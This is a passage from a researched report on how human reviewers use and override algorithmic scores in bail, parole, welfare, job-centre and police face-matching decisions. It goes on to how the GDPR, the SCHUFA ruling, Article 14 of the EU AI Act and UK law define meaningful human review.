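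Everyone in this study was out of prison, so researchers could see whether each person was arrested again. They could not see what would have happened under a different level of supervision, and officers chose whom to treat differently. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers chose stricter supervision for riskier people, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. But those people were older on average and had fewer previous felony arrests, which might make a new arrest less likely. Randomly assigning officers to parolees would not remove this problem, because the analysis compares people who received an override with people who didn't.

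The paper is also inconsistent about how many overrides were strict, since one table lists 1,254 strict and 941 lenient overrides and another implies the reverse. One of its two authors works for the department that supervises the parolees. The study is better evidence of how often officers override near a threshold than of what their overrides achieve.

### Poland's three profiles

Overrides were much rarer in Polish job centres. Between 2014 and 2019, staff interviewed unemployed people and a computer scored each answer from 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on the information society. The total score placed each person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The German research institute HIIG reports that 2% were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

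Staff at Polish job centres accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases, though they did not seem to think the profiles were excellent. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

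Staff may also have disagreed with the profiles more often than the 99.4% figure suggests. They conducted the interview, and the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. An employee who thought a person belonged in another profile could perhaps have changed the result by recording a different answer, which would not count as an override. The rarity of overrides would also make it hard to learn whether they helped. At six per 1,000 cases, a job centre that profiled 2,000 people would have about 12 overrides to examine, and these would probably be unusual cases.

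### Matching faces after an alert

An alert from London's police cameras shows an officer two photographs and in effect labels them "same person". To judge how well officers tell faces apart, the force would need to know how often they reject false matches and how often they dismiss correct ones. The second figure is hard to establish because nobody checks the identity of a person who walks away.

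The label could change how well officers tell faces apart, which would change the sensitivity index (d′), or it could only make them more willing to say "same". An experiment can separate these effects by showing some people the label and others the same pairs without it. Suppose that people without a label say "same" for 80% of matching pairs and 20% of different ones, and people who see the label "same person" say it for 90% and 35%. d′ is about 1.7 in both groups, so the label has changed only their willingness to say "same".

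Accepting more matches after seeing the label can be sensible when most alerts are correct. If 98 of every 100 alerts are correct, people who see the label reject about 10 correct matches instead of 20, and accept only 0.3 more false ones. If half the matches are false, as they might be when police search a large database for an unknown suspect, the same shift raises total mistakes from 20 to 22.5 per 100. More of those mistakes would be accepted false matches, which can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

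A police force that wanted an independent second opinion could adapt the DWP's blind referrals by having another member of staff compare the photographs without knowing that they came from an alert.

### Format, blame, approval and workload

Courts and agencies rarely change only the display, so it is hard to tell whether officials are responding to a score, to a label or to the consequences of disagreeing with it. The closest example to a display-only change is a reform in Kentucky, where judges saw risk scores without recommendations until June 2011, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). They then received recommendations too, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off.

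Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023). A recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The judges already had the scores, so the recommendation gave them little new information about the defendant. Albright's results are consistent with judges following recommendations because doing so exposes them to less blame if the defendant commits a crime. If so, the format mattered mainly because it changed who would be held responsible, and the effects of format and responsibility can't be fully separated.

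Even so, judges did not follow most of the advice. According to Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions*, the Kentucky tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, before drifting back. At least 55 of every 90 such recommendations therefore did not result in that kind of release. A recommendation can strongly affect cases near a cut-off and still barely change the overall release rate.

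Judges are more exposed to blame for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime than for detaining someone needlessly, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, with no detectable fall in misconduct. Fear of blame may therefore encourage judges to follow advice to detain and to override advice to release.

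However, being answerable for a decision can make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. It may matter whether officials have to answer for how well they checked a case or only for how it turned out, because officials judged only on outcomes can be punished for a sensible override that ends badly.

Staff at the Allegheny hotline needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a call with a mandatory flag. Among calls whose recalculated score was high enough for that flag, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. Three things changed at once for most of these calls: staff saw a high score, saw the word "mandatory", and needed approval to turn the call down. Comparing calls just below and just above the cut-off of 18 could separate the effect of the score from the effects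 of the other two, since the predicted risk would be nearly the same. To separate the effect of the word from that of the approval rule, the county would have to require approval for only a random half of flagged calls.

Workload affects overrides too. The hotline investigated about 45% of calls before and after it introduced the score, probably because the agency investigates as many as it has staff for. A worker who overrides a flag may therefore agree that the risk is high but think that another family needs the visit more. Hiring more investigators would reduce overrides of this kind even if the staff's opinion of the score stayed the same. None of these field studies varied the caseload, so the best evidence on workload still comes from the simulated chemical plant described earlier, where students with an extra task checked fewer alarms.

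## What the law asks of human review

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London local government body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two legal roles for human review in the UK. Review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", which makes it subject to extra rules. Review can also be a legal duty itself. It has similar roles under EU data protection law, and the EU's AI Act adds requirements for how developers design the systems that people review.

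### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person, such as refusing a benefit, or similarly significant effects, such as refusing an online credit application.

An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review can therefore come before a decision and keep it outside Article 22, or come afterwards as a safeguard.

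Article 22 of the GDPR does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and more than a token gesture, as Rijo reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). A benefits officer who approves every "fraud" label without looking at the file would not meet that standard.

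According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that these decisions were fully automated, so the case gives little guidance on harder cases in which a person reviewed the decision. Uber has appealed.

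### When the score is itself the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a process with a bank, and perhaps a person, at the end. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency gave OQ her score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy when she asked what had gone into it. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

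The court held that computing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have had one to give her.

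The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a decision can break the rule even if nobody complains. (Rijo reports that the European Commission later tried to change this reading.)

The SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much human review is enough. The agency computed the score automatically, and the court did not examine how carefully bank staff considered each application. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), the result depended on the German court's factual finding about how banks used the score. A score that lenders often disregarded might not count as a decision.

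Agreement alone is weak evidence that a lender relies strongly on a score. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's decisions matched 70% of the tool's recommendations even when the judge had not seen them. Lenders might likewise refuse most low-scoring applicants because the problems that lowered their scores are also obvious in the file. To measure the score's influence, a court would need evidence of what lenders would have done without it.

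The ruling may also matter less where one organisation both computes the score and makes the decision. The court was worried about cases where one company can explain the score but another makes the decision. Amsterdam ran Smart Check itself, so the city could not have blamed an outside agency if it could not explain a flag.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest design requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in credit, policing and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to this work must be able to:

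- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 covers what reviewers are able to do and sets no minimum for how many of the system's mistakes they must catch. It requires only awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough. In Li and colleagues' experiment, warning people that a system was overconfident made them follow it less but did not make them significantly more accurate.

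For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply in many of the places where such systems are used.

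A second check can prevent false matches, but it also leads people to reject more correct ones. The imaginary reviewers from the previous section accept 90% of correct matches and 35% of false ones when they see the label "same person". If two of them judge independently and a match needs both to accept it, they will accept 81% of correct matches and about 12% of false ones. When half the system's matches are false, mistakes fall from 22.5 to about 16 per 100 matches. When 98% are correct, mistakes rise from 10.5 to about 19, though fewer of them are accepted false matches, which could lead to someone being stopped.

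Two people looking at the same photographs are not really independent. Article 14 requires separate verification, but it does not require the organisation to hide the first person's answer from the second. It also does not require either person to check other evidence, such as the police records that helped to clear Shaun Thompson.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, and delays in writing them were one reason for the postponement. A standard on oversight could be more specific than Article 14 about what a reviewer's screen should show.

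### Whether reviewers must see a score

Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 mentions showing the reviewer a score, a confidence level or the distance from a threshold. The GDPR requires organisations to give the person affected by a solely automated decision "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Rijo, the CJEU ruled in 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit its claim to an authority or court. An applicant could therefore be entitled to an explanation that the staff member handling the complaint has never seen.

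Some commentators read more into the AI Act than it states. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, treats a "settled answer with no uncertainty signal" as a failure to address automation bias and recommends looking for an indication of confidence. The guide infers this from the Act's duty to keep reviewers aware of the bias.

The duty to help reviewers interpret the output correctly may support the same conclusion better. A benefits officer who sees only "fraud" may give a bank letter the wrong weight. But a developer could reply that a poorly calibrated score is even harder to interpret, or that the system's users decide better with labels, as the loan specialists did. Since Article 14 requires what is appropriate and proportionate, evidence from the system's actual users would probably be the best answer to either argument.

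### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR from 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

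Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, are still more tightly restricted.

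The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) gives five criteria for a reviewer. The reviewer should review the decision when the review can still make a difference, be able to influence the outcome, have authority to change it, be trained to understand the system and its limitations, and take into account the data behind the decision. The review should happen in every case, before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed.

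These criteria cover much of what makes an override meaningful, but they include no minimum time per case and no check on whether overrides tend to correct mistakes. Staff could meet the criteria and still make decisions worse, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study apparently did.

The guidance may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator expected to finish it in summer 2026, with a statutory code to follow no earlier than 2027. But in November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. That report also warned that a decision can still fall under the rules even with some human involvement, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*.

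The test for Britain's intelligence services is much looser. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. Giving an officer a "reject" button would apparently be enough to keep a decision out of that category, even if the officer never used it.

### A bare label under each rule

Suppose a benefits office shows its staff only "fraud" or "no fraud" for each application and lets them accept or reject the label. Whether this is lawful depends largely on factors the label does not determine.

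| Rule | What would help the office | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Staff examine each application and reach their own decision | Staff approve labels without checking |
| SCHUFA | Staff often decide differently from the label | An outside company supplies the label, and staff rely on it in almost every case |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff know how often flags are wrong and when to distrust them | Staff cannot tell what "fraud" means or why it might be wrong |
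| UK general rule | A trained person with authority reviews every case before the decision | The office checks only a sample, or checks after stopping payments |
| UK intelligence services rule | Staff have an opportunity to reject the label | Labels take effect with no such opportunity |

Showing reviewers the score would help most with complying with Article 14. It would not be a defence under SCHUFA, because the lenders in that case received a probability and the court still treated the score as the decision.

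In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The flag is close to a bare label, but the manager can check it by counting the late arrivals. Staff in Amsterdam could not have checked a score based on 15 features so easily, which may be why profiling is a factor in the British test.

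The criteria fit some other designs awkwardly. DWP staff don't know that a model referred the benefit requests they review, so they can hardly take its limitations into account. The DWP could argue that the model only chooses which requests staff examine, and that staff make the decisions themselves.

In the earlier example of abstention, reviewers handled the 200 applications below 80% confidence, and the system decided the other 800 alone. Those 800 decisions would be solely automated, so the office would need an exception under Article 22 or the safeguards required by British law. Under the ICO's draft, checking a random sample of the 800 would not make the rest human decisions.

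### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green, whose bail and loan experiments with Chen were described earlier, argues that requiring human oversight can make flawed systems seem acceptable. He cites evidence that people are often bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. If so, a rule that relies on them to catch mistakes gives little protection, but it lets an agency justify adopting a doubtful system because a person has the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the reviewer.

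Green would instead put the burden on institutions. He proposes that they justify and evaluate a system and submit it to democratic review and approval, according to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Under this approach, Amsterdam would have to show that Smart Check and its reviewers worked before relying on them. The city piloted the system and then shelved it, which reviewers could not have done by overriding individual classifications.

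The evidence on overrides only partly supports Green's first premise, because a minority of the bail judges did better than the algorithm and hotline staff in Allegheny County caught some badly wrong scores. His concern about false reassurance applies whenever an agency assumes that review works without testing it, even if some reviewers do well.

Supporters of human review can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. It also gives people someone who must listen to them, consider their evidence and answer for the result. This can be valuable even if the reviewer is less accurate than the system on an average case, because contested cases are not average.

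Suppose a system flags 1,000 people and is wrong about 200 of them. If half the wrongly flagged people ask for a review and 5% of the others do, the reviewer sees 140 cases, of which 100 (71%) are mistakes. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 cases would find mistakes in only 20%. People who ask for a review can also supply information the system didn't have, such as a bank letter.

The other 100 wrongly flagged people get no help. They may not know a system was involved, or may be unable to argue their case. The Dutch authority found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, which would have made those decisions harder to contest. In Britain, the police can withhold the usual safeguards to avoid prejudicing an investigation if they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The person affected may then have no chance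 to supply evidence, so the protection depends on the reviewer finding it.

Green's proposal is compatible with a right to contest decisions, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. An institution that tests a system before deployment can find out that most of its flags are wrong, which individual appeals may take years to reveal. But even a system that passes the test will make mistakes about some people, who will need a reviewer who can consider evidence other than the label.
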